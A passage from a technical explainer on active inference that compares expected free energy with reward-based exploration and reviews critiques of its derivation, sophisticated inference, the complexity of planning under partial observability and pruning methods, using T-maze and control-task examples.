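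Random exploration does not depend on what an action is likely to reveal. The ε-greedy method, common in reinforcement learning, takes a random action in a fixed share of cases and otherwise the action that currently looks best. Its random choices would include the cue equally often whether the cue was right 95% or 50% of the time. Under expected free energy, the value of consulting the cue falls to zero as its reliability falls to 50%. Sajid and colleagues compared the approaches in a grid world with no reward signal. Their active inference agent sought information, while an ε-greedy agent did not. A reinforcement learning agent that kept Bayesian beliefs behaved much like the active inference agent, so an agent doesn't need expected free energy to explore this way.

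Curiosity can also drive behaviour when an agent has no goal. Friston and colleagues placed a simulated rat in a maze of 64 squares, some of which gave a mild shock, without telling it which ones or giving it a destination. The novelty term led it to visit nearly every square in 64 moves, because squares became less attractive once explored. Without the term, the rat returned to its starting square after one move and stayed there. When the curious rat was given a preference for the centre, it explored mainly around there and learned the shortest safe route within four attempts of eight moves each.

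However, a preference does not guarantee that the information will be useful, as the worthless cue showed. Wilson and colleagues propose counting only information about observations the agent has preferences over, such as rewards and punishments. Taken literally, this would remove the cue's value in the one-step example, because the rat has no preference between the cue's two readings. The rat would have to look at least one step further ahead to see why the cue was worth visiting.

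## Whether expected free energy is justified, and what it adds to reward

The rat in the worked example read the cue because expected free energy counts information as a benefit in itself. Designers of reinforcement learning agents often add a similar term to the reward and call it an exploration bonus. Active inference researchers make the stronger claim that their term follows from the free energy principle and doesn't have to be added. The term could improve an agent's behaviour even if that derivation fails, so the derivation and the term's usefulness need separate evidence.

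### From free energy now to free energy later

The usual argument has three steps:

1. An agent acts to minimise its free energy, which keeps its observations unsurprising.
2. An agent that plans must therefore expect to choose plans that keep its free energy low in the future. If it expected otherwise, it would choose plans that raise its free energy, which contradicts the first step.
3. The agent has no future observations yet, so it averages over the ones it predicts. That average is the expected free energy.

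Beren Millidge, Alexander Tschantz and Christopher Buckley object to the third step in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?* They argue that a natural extension into the future should keep two properties of variational free energy. It should compare the agent's belief after an observation with its model, and it should never be smaller than the surprise. They derive a quantity that has both properties, the *free energy of the future*. It looks almost the same as the expected free energy:

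Free energy of the future = E[ log q(s | o, π) − log p̃(o, s) ]

Expected free energy = E[ log q(s | π) − log p̃(o, s) ]

Here p̃(o, s) is the agent's world model, biased so that preferred observations are likely. The free energy of the future uses the agent's belief after the observation, while the expected free energy uses its belief before it. The average difference between these two terms is the information gain, so the expected free energy equals the free energy of the future minus the information gain.

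Because of that subtraction, lowering the expected free energy doesn't guarantee a limit on expected surprise. Expected surprise can't exceed an upper bound, but expected free energy normally lies below it. An agent can therefore lower its expected free energy by learning more while its observations stay as surprising as before.

At the start of the worked example, the cue scored −0.49 and each arm −0.37. Adding the information gain back brings all three options to 0, so the rat has no reason to read the cue. Millidge and colleagues go further, saying that the free energy of the future discourages exploration. That depends on how the preferences enter the biased model. If they replace the part of the model that specifies how states produce observations, information gain counts against an option. The cue then scores +0.49 and each arm +0.37, and the rat goes straight to an arm.

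Millidge and colleagues conclude that the information term is part of the expected free energy by construction. They do not dispute that the term is useful, and they keep it in their proposed replacement, the *free energy of the expected future*, which measures how far the agent's predictions about states and observations are from its biased model. This quantity has the advantage of becoming ordinary variational free energy once the observation arrives, so an agent could use it for both perception and planning.

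But the replacement also subtracts ambiguity, which makes unpredictable observations attractive. For the rat, this cancels the cue's advantage. The cue offers 0.49 nats of information and 0.20 of ambiguity, an arm offers 0.37 and 0.33, and every option scores −0.69. Looking at the lamp that glows red or green at random would also score −0.69.

### Four formulas under one name

In *Reframing the Expected Free Energy*, Théophile Champion and colleagues found a related gap. They looked for one definition that would yield all four formulas for expected free energy in the literature. Two formulas use preferences over observations. One adds risk to ambiguity, and the other adds information gain to expected log-preference. The remaining two use preferences over states. One adds the risk over states to the ambiguity, and the other rearranges the same terms to reward plans that keep many states within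 reach.

Champion and colleagues could recover all four formulas, two of them as upper bounds, by starting from risk over observations plus ambiguity. But they knew of no way to derive that starting point from anything more basic. Risk over states plus ambiguity can be derived by assuming that the agent aims to reach its preferred distribution over states. But the formulas with preferences over observations are only lower bounds on it, and minimising a lower bound does not minimise the quantity it bounds.

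Recovering all four also restricts what the agent may prefer. Suppose there are two states, and a sensor reports the true one 60% of the time. An agent might want to see the first reading 80% of the time. But even if the agent is always in the first state, that reading appears only 60% of the time, so no preference over states matches this preference over readings. Solving for one gives the two states "probabilities" of 2 and −1.

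The rat breaks the same rule, because its preference prior makes reward about 400 times as probable as punishment (e⁶ ≈ 403), while even in the correct arm reward is only nine times as common. Its scores were still correct, because the two formulas with preferences over observations are equal whether or not the rule holds. But the scores lose their link to the formula that has a derivation. Champion and colleagues leave designers to either pick preferences that fit the sensors or give up the link between the formulas.

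### Building curiosity into the model

Another reply keeps variational free energy as the only quantity to minimise and changes the model instead. Two papers called *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* develop it. De Vries, Nuijten and colleagues (2025) proved the central result without running simulations, and Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries (2026) refined and tested it. They multiply the world model by the preference prior and by three *epistemic priors*, which make certain futures more probable:

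- plans that leave many future states possible
- states in which the agent can predict its observations well
- observations that would teach the agent about its model's parameters.

The variational free energy of this enlarged model then splits into familiar parts:

F = E[ G(π) ] + complexity + constant

G(π) is the expected free energy of plan π, here with preferences over states. E averages over the plans the agent is considering. Complexity measures how far the agent's beliefs about the future diverge from what its world model alone predicts.

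This shows that an agent can minimise expected free energy by minimising a variational free energy, but not that every agent described by the free energy principle must do so. An agent without the epistemic priors also minimises a free energy, but it isn't curious. Nuijten and colleagues say they constructed the priors to make the formula split this way. The priors also depend on beliefs the agent is still computing, so the agent has to adjust both until they are consistent. Millidge and colleagues' objection still applies in a milder form, because the designer now adds the curiosity to the model instead of to the score.

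The practical gain is that planning becomes a standard inference problem, for which many algorithms exist. De Vries and colleagues particularly want an agent to be able to interrupt its planning at any time and still get a usable answer, which they consider hard to achieve with hand-written search procedures.

Nuijten and colleagues tested the epistemic priors in a T-shaped maze with a perfectly reliable cue. Across 200 episodes, the agent with these priors always read the cue and found the reward. Without them, the agent never read the cue and found the reward about half the time.

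### Planning that counts on luck

In planning as inference, the agent assumes that it reached its goal and infers which actions probably took it there, rather than asking which action will lead to the goal. This can make an action look good because it is common among successes, even if it rarely leads to success. For example, many of the people who became rich this week may have bought a lottery ticket, but buying a ticket is still very unlikely to make someone rich.

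Suppose an agent can take a guaranteed reward of 1 or a gamble that gives a reward of 5 with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing. The gamble's expected reward is only 0.5. Planning as inference weights each outcome by the exponential of its reward, so the safe option gets a weight of e¹ ≈ 2.7 and the gamble 0.1 × e⁵ + 0.9 × e⁰ ≈ 15.7. The agent therefore gambles with probability 85%. If it gambles, it also believes that it will win with probability 94%, because assuming a good result changes its beliefs about chance as well as about its own actions.

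The remedy has two parts, which Nuijten and de Vries combine in their later agent. First, they fix the agent's beliefs about how states follow from actions to the world model's predictions, because planning can't change the odds. In the example, the chance of winning stays at 10%, and the agent takes the safe option with probability 62%. It still gambles sometimes because random actions lower the free energy. Second, they remove this incentive by adding the entropy of the agent's actions to the free energy, a correction from Miguel Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues. Only the expected reward then matters, and the agent always takes the safe option.

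Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries tested that correction in a larger task, where an agent had to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal in a grid of two rooms while seeing only the nine squares around it. The agent succeeded in 4% of 100 episodes without the correction and in 89% with it. Adding the epistemic priors left success at 89% and lengthened the average episode from 27 to 31 steps. The agent came across the key and the door as it moved around, so deliberately looking for information didn't help.

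Nuijten, Lukashchuk and colleagues (2026), in *What Type of Inference is Active Inference?*, brought the two lines of work together. They proved that the epistemic priors amount to adding entropies to the free energy, just as the planning correction does. The full quantity to minimise is:

F + Σ H[ a | s ] + Σ ( 2 H[ o | s′, A ] − H[ s′ | s, a ] − H[ o | s′ ] )

The sums run over the steps of the simulated future. At each step the agent is in state s, takes action a, arrives in state s′ and observes o. A stands for the unknown parameters of its model. H[ a | s ] is the planning correction. One of the two H[ o | s′, A ] terms is the ambiguity. The other and − H[ o | s′ ] add up to minus the novelty. The remaining term, − H[ s′ | s, a ], favours actions that leave several states possible.

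The team added the corrections one after another in three small grid worlds, with 1,000 episodes in each. On the frozen lake, the agent must avoid hidden holes, and a scan makes all its later observations clearer. In the rock field, it can check whether a rock is valuable before taking it, or leave at once for a reward of 1. In the Wumpus world, it looks for gold among pits and a monster, and each scan makes only one observation clearer.

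| Corrections | Frozen lake, success | Rock field, reward | Wumpus world, success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | 1.00 | 1% |
| Planning only | 55% | 1.00 | 6% |
| Planning and future states | 50% | 1.00 | 24% |
| All | 96% | 4.01 | 41% |

In the rock field, every agent except the fully corrected one walked straight to the exit. Trying an unchecked rock loses reward on average, and an agent that places no value on information has no reason to check one. An older algorithm that leaves out novelty reached 96% on the lake, but did no better than planning alone in the other two worlds. Reducing ambiguity is enough when a scan improves all later observations, but not when it gives only a single reading.

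Even the full method failed in most Wumpus episodes. It also has no proof of convergence, and the team had to set one of its parameters by hand for each environment.

### When it agrees with reward maximisation

An active inference agent can have the same goal as a reward-maximising one if its designer turns rewards into preferences. Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference*, make the preferred probability of each state proportional to exp(βR), where R is its reward and β sets how strongly the agent prefers high rewards. When the agent can observe the state directly, the expected free energy of a plan is then, apart from a constant:

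G(π) = − β E[ R ] − H[ q(s | π) ]

The second term favours plans that could lead to many different states. Suppose one plan leads to a state with reward 1, and another leads with equal probability to either of two states with reward 0.9. With β = 1, the plans score −1.00 and −1.59, so the agent chooses the second, giving up some reward to keep more states possible. With β = 10, they score −10.00 and −9.69, so it chooses the first, which has the larger reward. The agent's choice changes at a β of about 7.

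Da Costa and colleagues proved that as β grows without limit, a plan that minimises expected free energy also maximises expected reward. The entropy then only breaks ties between equally rewarding plans.

The best plan may still be worse than the best policy, as in the example of the robot on the slippery floor. *Backward induction*, the standard method for maximising reward, finds the best last action for every possible state, then the best action before it, and so on back to the present. Standard active inference scores fixed plans instead, and Da Costa and colleagues found that it guarantees the best action only when the agent looks one step ahead. Sophisticated inference, which also simulates the agent's later beliefs and choices, guarantees the best action for any finite horizon. Both results assume that the agent already knows how the world works and which states are rewarding.

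A reward maximiser can also seek information. A robot that simulates how the cue in the alcove would change its belief will make the detour to improve its chance of a reward. It needs no separate term for information, because the benefit appears within its planning horizon. The separate term matters when the benefit lies further ahead than the agent can simulate, or when the agent doesn't yet know enough about the world to predict the benefit.

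The agent then needs an exchange rate between information and reward. In reinforcement learning, this is the weight of the exploration bonus. Active inference appears to do without such a weight, but Nuijten and de Vries show that it is hidden in the scale of the preferences. If the preference prior is proportional to exp(r/τ), where r is the reward, a plan's cost is:

− r/τ − information gain

Multiplying by τ does not change which plan is best, and gives:

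− r − τ × information gain

Choosing τ is therefore the same as choosing the weight of a bonus. In active inference, the choice is a statement about preferences, measured in nats, but someone still has to make it.

### Learning four tasks from scratch

In November 2026 Nuijten and de Vries tested whether expected free energy helps an agent that has to learn its whole world model. They used four standard control problems. In *pendulum*, the agent swings a pendulum up and holds it upright. In *mountain car*, it drives a car whose engine is too weak to climb a hill directly, so the car must rock back and forth to build up speed. In *acrobot*, it swings the tip of a two-part pendulum above a line. In *cart-pole*, it swings a pole upright by moving the cart that carries it.

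Each task starts at rest at the bottom, and the reward is the same everywhere except near the goal. An agent that has never been near the goal therefore can't tell from the reward where the goal is.

The agent's world model consists of neural networks, and its curiosity depends on knowing where they are unreliable. Ordinary networks are often overconfident about situations unlike their training data. Nuijten and de Vries made only the last layer of each network Bayesian, which means that the agent keeps a probability distribution over that layer's weights instead of a single value for each. The information it expects to gain about how states change then has a simple formula:

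information gain = (d/2) log( 1 + φᵀSφ )

Here φ is the list of features the network computes from a state and an action, S summarises the data collected so far, and d is the number of state variables. The product φᵀSφ is small for situations like those in the data and large for unfamiliar ones. It covers only the uncertainty in the last layer, but takes very little computation.

The agent uses receding-horizon control. At every step, it simulates 16 trajectories over the next 40 steps and adjusts its planned actions ten times to lower the expected free energy. It retrains its networks every 100 steps on everything it has experienced. It has no habit or stored policy.

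Nuijten and de Vries ran each method for ten episodes, or 3,000 to 5,000 steps in total, from each of ten random starting points. They compared the agent with a version without its information terms and with three other methods, PETS, MBPO and SAC. PETS plans by sampling action sequences. They tested it with and without a bonus for visiting states on which its networks disagree, and chose the best weight for this bonus separately for each task. MBPO trains a policy on short simulated rollouts, and SAC trains one on real experience alone. The table shows the share of the tenth episode that each method spent in the goal region.

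| Method | Pendulum | Mountain car | Acrobot | Cart-pole |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full agent | 75% | 38% | 21% | 89% |
| Without information terms | 0% | 0% | 0% | 89% |
| PETS | 0% | 0% | 3% | 42% |
| PETS with bonus | 27% | 33% | 13% | 42% |
| MBPO | 23% | 21% | 2% | 30% |
| SAC | 0% | 0% | 0% | 8% |
| Random actions | 3% | 32% | 3% | 5% |

The cleanest comparison is between the full agent and a version without the information terms, because both use the same model and planner. The reduced agent never reached the goal in the tenth episode of three tasks, although random actions sometimes did. The goal lay beyond its 40-step horizon, so every future it could simulate looked equally good, and it stayed near its starting position. By the tenth episode, it had visited 0.2% of the acrobot's possible states, measured on a coarse grid, compared with 17% for the full agent.

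The full agent became less curious as it learned. After one episode with the pendulum, it expected to gain a median of 0.105 nats of information in unvisited regions, where the pendulum moves fast, and 0.038 in visited ones, so it went to the unvisited regions. By the tenth episode, information contributed about 0.03 nats per step, compared with a preference of about 7 nats for the goal over everywhere else. In runs of 100 episodes, the agent kept its skill and held the pendulum upright in 82% of the last ten.

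On the cart-pole, the information terms made no difference. Uniformly random actions swing the light pole through the upright position in half of all episodes, so an agent finds the goal without looking for it. The terms were also unnecessary when Nuijten and de Vries gave a reward that rose steadily towards the goal. With that reward, the agent without information terms succeeded every time on both tasks they tried, the pendulum and the cart-pole, and PETS was no longer significantly worse than the full agent.

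The mountain car figures are weak evidence of how well the agent controls the car. The usual version of the task ends when the car reaches the goal, but here the episode continued. A car that passes the hilltop stays at the far edge unless it drives back, and a car taking random actions got there often enough to spend 32% of its time in the goal region. The full agent did only slightly better because it tried to stop on the slope just below the hilltop, where its preference was strongest.

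The team had originally planned to count successes instead of measuring time in the goal region. It changed the measure after the experiment because random actions would have counted as successful in most acrobot episodes. By the original measure, the full agent reached the mountain car's goal in 20 of 20 runs, and PETS with a bonus reached it in 10 of 20. On the acrobot, the full agent succeeded in 20 runs and PETS with a bonus in 18, and the difference was no longer significant.

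The results support curiosity more strongly than they support the derivation of expected free energy. The full agent's information term works exactly like a bonus with a weight of τ = 1, and its advantage over PETS with a bonus could come from its different model or planner. The team also reimplemented the competing methods and gave PETS smaller networks than in the published version, to match its own agent's networks.

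One weight suited every task, which may be what distinguishes the agent. On the three tasks where Nuijten and de Vries varied τ, all six runs succeeded at every value from 0.1 to 1. At τ = 10, some agents kept exploring instead of holding the goal, and only two of six succeeded on the cart-pole. PETS needed a bonus weight of 10 for the pendulum and 1 for the mountain car, and it failed on the cart-pole in all six runs with either weight. Nuijten and de Vries expect the best τ to change on larger problems, because the information gain grows with the number of state and observation variables while the preference does not.

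They describe the work as a proof of concept. They gave the agent the reward function, so it only had to learn how the world works. Its model stays fixed between retrainings, so a surprising observation can take up to 100 steps to affect its plans. The score also counts the information in a region again for every step spent there, although a second visit would teach the agent much less than the first.

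Nuijten and de Vries also tried a cart-pole with walls close to the cart, and no method succeeded in any of six runs. Their agent's networks predict smooth motion, but a cart that hits a wall stops abruptly. Collisions made up 18% of the data but caused 62% of the error in the cart's predicted speed.

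## Simulating future beliefs, and why the number of paths explodes

The rat in the worked example read the cue without first working out what it would do with the information. Likewise, an agent that scores fixed plans over several steps predicts the results of its actions but not how it would react to what it observes. In *sophisticated inference*, which Friston and colleagues introduced in 2020, the agent also predicts what it would believe after each possible observation and what it would then do. The name comes from economics, where a sophisticated player has beliefs about beliefs, either its own or an opponent's.

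### The recursion

Suppose the agent holds a belief b and is considering an action a. It scores the action as follows:

1. It predicts which observations the action could bring and how probable each one is.
2. It computes the expected free energy of this single step, g(b, a), in the usual way.
3. For each possible observation o, it uses Bayes' rule to find the belief b′ that it would then hold.
4. From each b′, it scores every action a′ that it could take next by repeating this procedure with one step fewer to go.
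5. It converts those scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which gives a prediction of its own next choice.
6. It averages the later scores over its predicted choices and over the observations, and adds the average to g(b, a).

As a formula:

G(b, a) = g(b, a) + Σₒ q(o | b, a) Σₐ′ P(a′ | b′) G(b′, a′)

At the horizon there is nothing left to simulate, so only g(b, a) remains. The third step requires a model of the agent's later beliefs, and the fifth requires a model of its later actions.

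Reinforcement learning has a similar recursion, the *Bellman equation*:

V(s) = maxₐ [ R(s, a) + Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ]

V(s) is the most reward the agent can expect from state s onwards. In both formulas, an action's value is its immediate value plus the value the agent can expect from the situation it leads to. But the Bellman equation moves between states, while sophisticated inference moves between beliefs. The Bellman equation also assumes that the agent will always choose its best action later, whereas the softmax allows for some poor choices. Friston and colleagues note that without allowing for poor choices, sophisticated inference plans in the same way as Bayes-adaptive reinforcement learning, which also simulates its own learning but can use any reward function.

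### The T-maze in two steps

Suppose the rat now has two moves, with the other numbers unchanged from the worked example. Once it enters an arm, it has to stay there and gets nothing further.

Reading the cue scores −0.49, as before. The rat can then enter the arm the cue indicates, which scores −2.24 whichever arm that is. The total is −2.73, compared with −0.37 for entering an arm at once. By following the cue, the rat expects a reward 86% of the time instead of 50%, and an average log-preference of 2.16 instead of 0.

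These figures assume that the rat will make the best choice after reading the cue. At a precision of 1, the softmax instead gives it an 89% chance of following the cue, a 10% chance of looking at the cue again and a 1% chance of entering the wrong arm. The total is then −2.47, which is still enough to raise the probability of reading the cue from 36% with one step of foresight to 80% with two.

The fixed plan "cue, then left" scores only −0.86, the sum of −0.49 and −0.37. It sends the rat to the left arm even if the cue points right, so the expected log-preference stays at 0. The score also counts some information twice. It includes 0.86 nats about where the reward is, but the rat's initial uncertainty was only 0.69 nats, and the cue and the arm together would provide 0.57. The same double counting makes "cue, then cue again" the best fixed plan, at −0.99, even if the second look can only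 repeat the first.

Here the mistake doesn't affect the rat's behaviour, because after reading the cue it updates its belief, replans and goes to the right place. But replanning can't help if the first step scores so badly that the rat never takes it. Suppose reading the cue is mildly unpleasant, with a log-preference of −1. "Cue, then left" now scores +0.14, so a rat that compares fixed plans goes straight to an arm. The sophisticated rat scores the cue at −1.73 and still reads it. Friston and colleagues simulated a similar case in which the rat could also stay at its starting point. A rat that looked one move ahead never left. A sophisticated rat that looked two moves ahead read the cue until it had learned where the reward was, and from the twelfth trial went there directly.

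In *Sophisticated Policies from Epistemic Priors*, Nuijten and de Vries tested agents in a maze where a good plan has to adapt to random events. An agent could take a safe reward of 0.33 or try for a reward of 1 at one of two possible goals, losing 1 if it chose the wrong one. A cue identified the correct goal but then dropped the agent at a random place, so no fixed sequence of moves led from the cue to the goal. Over 100 episodes with a horizon of three steps, agents that scored fixed plans by expected free energy read the cue in 55% of episodes and reached the correct goal in 12%. Agents using sophisticated inference read the cue in every episode and reached the correct goal in 95%.

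Nuijten and de Vries also tried an agent that finds its policy by minimising variational free energy, without building a tree of futures. It reached the correct goal in 98% of episodes. When they prevented its later actions from depending on later states, it still read the cue every time but reached the goal in only 1% of episodes. All these agents replanned after every step, so replanning did not make up for this restriction.

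### How much the information term adds

Like the robot that makes a detour to the alcove, a reward maximiser that plans over beliefs would read the cue too. It uses a Bellman equation with beliefs in place of states:

V(b) = maxₐ [ Σₛ b(s) R(s, a) + Σₒ q(o | b, a) V(b′) ]

If the rewards equal the rat's log-preferences, reading the cue has a value of 2.16 and entering an arm at once has a value of 0. Under sophisticated inference, the cue's advantage is 2.37, of which only 0.21 comes from the information term. With a one-step horizon, only the information term would favour the cue.

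*Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs* (Wei, 2024) generalizes this comparison. Wei measures the value of information as the difference in expected reward between the best policy and a naive one, which plans as if it would never update its belief. In the T-maze, that difference is 2.16. A standard active inference agent predicts its future beliefs in the same naive way but adds the information gain to the reward. Wei proves a bound on how much reward such an agent can lose, and concludes that the information term approximately compensates for the missing belief updates.

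The T-maze suggests how rough this substitute can be. Doubling the rat's preferences raises the value of following the cue to 4.32 but leaves the information gain at 0.49 nats. Shrinking the preferences to a tenth of their original size lowers that value to 0.22, so the information term overstates it. A designer can correct for this by rescaling the preferences, but the right scale depends on how useful the information will be, which the agent did not simulate.

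The information gain term can still cause a problem when an agent simulates its later beliefs. Judged by reward alone, an agent does better, on average, the more certain it is. But information gain is usually larger when the agent is uncertain, because it has more to learn. Wei warns that this can distract the agent from its task.

### Counting the futures

A short planning horizon can trap an agent even if it knows its surroundings perfectly. Friston and colleagues placed a simulated rat in their maze of 64 squares and programmed it with the locations of the shock squares and a preference for the centre. When it planned three moves ahead, it stopped behind a barrier of shock squares near the centre, because every way around the barrier first led away from the centre. When it planned four moves ahead, it found the shortest route.

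Looking further ahead is expensive because the possibilities multiply. If an agent has k actions and plans n steps, the number of fixed plans is:

kⁿ

If each action can also lead to m different observations, the tree of simulated futures branches at both points. Maisto, Gregoretti and colleagues (2021), in *Active Inference Tree Search in Large POMDPs*, describe this tree as alternating between beliefs, where the agent chooses, and actions, where the world responds. The number of final branches, or leaves, is:

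(k × m)ⁿ

The number of policies grows faster still. With three observations per step, a three-step policy needs one first action, a second action for each of the three possible observations, and a third for each of the nine possible pairs. That makes 13 choices, and with four actions there are 4¹³ ways to make them. The general formula is:

k^((mⁿ − 1)/(m − 1))

The table shows the counts for four actions and three observations.

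| Steps | Plans | Leaves of the tree | Policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 12 | 4 |
| 3 | 64 | 1,728 | 67 million |
| 5 | 1,024 | 248,832 | 7 × 10⁷² |
| 8 | 65,536 | 430 million | a number with 1,975 digits |

Sophisticated inference chooses actions for each branch separately, because what the agent should do after one observation does not depend on what it would have done after another. For three steps, it examines 1,728 leaves instead of 67 million policies, but the tree still grows twelvefold with every step.

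Friston and colleagues report larger figures for their maze because they allow each of five actions to lead to any of the 64 squares. That gives about 10¹⁰ paths for four steps and 10¹⁵ for six. Their program evaluated only a few hundred paths because it ignored improbable branches.

Even fixed plans soon become too numerous. Champion, Bowman and Grześ (2022), in *Branching time active inference*, ran a standard active inference program on a laptop with 16 GB of memory. The agent could choose from seven actions and had to look far enough ahead to recognise a trap. Planning three steps ahead meant considering 343 plans and took 15 seconds. Planning five steps ahead meant considering 16,807 plans and took almost 20 minutes. At eight steps there were 5.8 million plans, and the program ran out of memory because it stored a separate belief for every plan at every step.

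### Why a table of states is not enough

An agent that can see the state can avoid most of this work by using backward induction, which Da Costa and colleagues trace to Ernst Zermelo's 1913 proof that chess has optimal strategies. In a 64-square maze, an agent with five actions has 390,625 possible eight-step plans. Backward induction needs only 2,560 scores, one for each combination of square, action and number of steps left. Paths that reach the same square at the same time can share these scores because the best way to continue from there is the same.

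This sharing fails when the agent can't see the state. Two rats at the centre of the T-maze may be in the same state, with the reward on the left, but the one that has read the cue should go left, while the other should read the cue first.

Suppose a designer ignores this, computes the value of each state and averages over the rat's belief. Going left is worth 2.4 if the reward is on the left, and going right is worth 2.4 if it is on the right. Reading the cue and then choosing an arm therefore appears to be worth 2.4, but so does waiting at the centre for one move, because the designer has in effect assumed that the rat will know the state by the time it chooses.

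A similar assumption probably explains another result from Nuijten and de Vries. Their planner without an information term never read the cue and reached the correct goal in only 44% of episodes. It let later actions depend directly on the goal's true location, whether or not the agent had visited the cue, so a visit appeared to add nothing. A planner that simulated its own observations would have had good reason to visit the cue, so the result doesn't show that a reward maximiser needs an information term.

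Information gain causes a further difficulty because it can't be stored in a table of states. If the rat is certain that the reward is on the left, or certain that it is on the right, the rat learns nothing from the cue. Both states would therefore score 0, as would any average of them, but at a 50–50 belief the cue provides 0.49 nats of information.

Dynamic programming is still possible if the agent uses beliefs instead of states, as in the second Bellman equation above. But even with only two states, a belief can be any number between 0 and 1, so a complete table would need infinitely many entries. Different histories also tend to produce different beliefs, so fewer paths can share scores.

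### A limit on every algorithm

*The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis, 1987) gave strong reasons to doubt that any algorithm can avoid the tree in every case. When the agent sees the state, it can find the best policy in polynomial time, meaning that the computation grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. When it sees the state only partly, the problem is *PSPACE-complete*, which means it is at least as hard as any problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and unlimited time. Most computer scientists believe that PSPACE-complete problems have no polynomial-time solution, although nobody had proved this when the paper appeared.

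Settling for a less than optimal policy doesn't remove the difficulty. *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies* considers only policies with a short description. Finding the best of these is probably somewhat easier than finding the best policy overall, but even computing the expected reward of a single one is hard in general. *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* shows that, for several versions of the problem, efficient algorithms probably cannot guarantee a result within a fixed factor of the best. If the horizon has no limit, no algorithm can always determine whether a good enough policy exists. *Complexity of Probabilistic Planning under Average Rewards* credits this result to Madani and colleagues.

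These results concern the worst case. The T-maze is also partially observable, yet finding its best policy takes only a few lines of arithmetic. Other problems may be easy too, but a designer can't count on one method to be both fast and reliable for every partially observable problem.

### The price of one simulated step

The counts above are numbers of simulated steps, and the computation per step varies. In a small maze, a step takes a few multiplications, but a robot that plans from camera images may have to run a large neural network for each step.

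*V-JEPA 2* (2025) describes a robot arm that plans with a world model of about 300 million parameters, trained on video. To choose one movement, the planner tried 800 candidates in each of ten rounds, looking only one step ahead. These 8,000 simulated steps took 16 seconds on a single graphics processor, or 2 milliseconds each. With Cosmos, a larger model that generates video, 800 steps took four minutes, or 0.3 seconds each. At that speed, picking up an object and putting it down would have taken more than an hour. To keep the horizon to one step, the researchers gave the robot pictures of intermediate goals, such as the object in its gripper.

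At 2 milliseconds per step, simulating just the last step of each of the 430 million branches in the eight-step tree would take about ten days.

Planning with a smaller model takes much less time. Hu, Dubost and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Geometry Matters for Planning with JEPA World Models*, timed two models on the same search of 9,000 five-step rollouts. The larger model took 91 seconds per plan and the smaller one 1.2 seconds. Running fewer rollouts also saves time, but it lowers the success rate. On a task of pushing an object into position, the smaller model succeeded in 86% of episodes with 9,000 rollouts, 81% with 2,000 and 26% with 30.

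By November 2026, planning in simulated tasks of this kind had become fast enough for real-time control. *Fast-JEPA* (2026) reports planning times of 10 to 17 milliseconds. *WA-JEPA* (2026) reports 32 milliseconds for a planner that calls its world model only four times and improves one proposed plan instead of comparing many.

However, such planners look for a good sequence of actions and do not simulate how they would react to each possible observation. Faster models would help much less with the full tree. Each extra step makes the tree twelve times larger, so a model that ran a thousand times faster would extend the horizon by fewer than three steps.

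## Ways to search less: pruning, sampling, dynamic programming and habits

Because a faster model extends the horizon so little, planners gain more by simulating fewer futures. They can drop branches that look bad, sample the tree instead of searching all of it, reuse one result in many places, or rely on what they learned from earlier planning. Each shortcut depends on an assumption about the futures the agent does not simulate, and the agent makes mistakes when that assumption is false.

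### Dropping branches that look bad

People who plan several moves ahead tend to abandon a plan as soon as it leads to a large loss. Da Costa and colleagues describe a similar rule for active inference agents, called the *Occam window*. The agent adds up a plan's expected free energy as it simulates further. If the total rises far above that of the best plan, the agent stops evaluating the plan and gives it a very low probability. If the plan really is bad, this has little effect on the agent's choices. At a precision of 1, for example, the agent would choose a plan that scores three nats worse than the best one only a twentieth as often as the best one.

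Friston and colleagues prune the tree of sophisticated inference by probability, so the agent follows only the paths it considers likely enough. *On Efficient Computation in Active Inference* (Paul, Sajid and colleagues, 2023) gives the cut-off as 1/16. If the agent would choose an action with a probability below 1/16, it doesn't simulate what follows that action. With two actions and a precision of 1, this removes any action that scores more than 2.7 nats worse than the other.

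With four actions and three observations per step, the full eight-step tree has 430 million leaves. Pruning reduces this to 1.7 million if it leaves two actions at every belief, and to 65,536 if it also removes one of the three observations. But even this smaller tree grows fourfold with every step, and Da Costa and colleagues conclude that pruning alone is not enough for long horizons. Champion and colleagues add that applying an Occam window directly saves memory but doesn't prevent the growth in computing time, because the agent must still calculate each plan's probability before discarding it.

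Pruning can also remove the best plan. Suppose a rat can wade through a cold stream or stay on the dry bank. The rat knows exactly what will happen, so each step's score is just the negative of its log-preference.

| First step | Score after one step | Best second step | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wade through the stream | +3 | Eat fruit on the far side (−6) | −3 |
| Stay on the bank | 0 | Eat a few berries (−1) | −1 |

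Over both steps, wading is better by two nats, and a rat that simulates both wades with a probability of 88%. But after one step, wading is three nats worse, and the softmax gives it a probability of 4.7%. An Occam window of two nats or the 1/16 threshold would therefore discard wading before the rat simulates the fruit.

The rule works better when preferences rise steadily towards the goal. Paul and colleagues describe a small grid in which an agent with such preferences could find its way by planning four steps ahead. An agent that preferred only the goal had to plan the whole eight-step route, because no shorter plan looked better than another.

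*Branch and bound* is a safer way to prune. The planner drops a branch only if even its best possible continuation would lose to a plan it has already found. If the rat knows that no single step can score below −6, it keeps simulating wading, because wading could still reach −3 and beat the −1 of the plan it has found. If the stream had added six nats to the score instead of three, wading could have reached 0 at best, and the rat could have dropped it without risk. A useful limit can be hard to find, though. If the rat knew only that no step scores below −50, it could rule out almost nothing.

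### Spending simulations on promising branches

*Monte Carlo tree search* does not decide in advance which branches to remove. It builds the tree a little at a time, and returns most often to the parts that have looked best so far. Each iteration has four stages:

1. Starting from the present, the planner follows the most promising branch until it reaches a point that it has not yet expanded.
2. It adds the situations that the available actions would lead to from there.
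3. It estimates how good those situations are.
4. It passes the estimates back towards the start, and updates the average score of every branch on the way.

When the iterations run out, the agent uses the averages or the number of visits to choose its next action. In active inference, a common measure of how promising a branch looks is:

UCT = −ḡ + C √( ln n / nⱼ )

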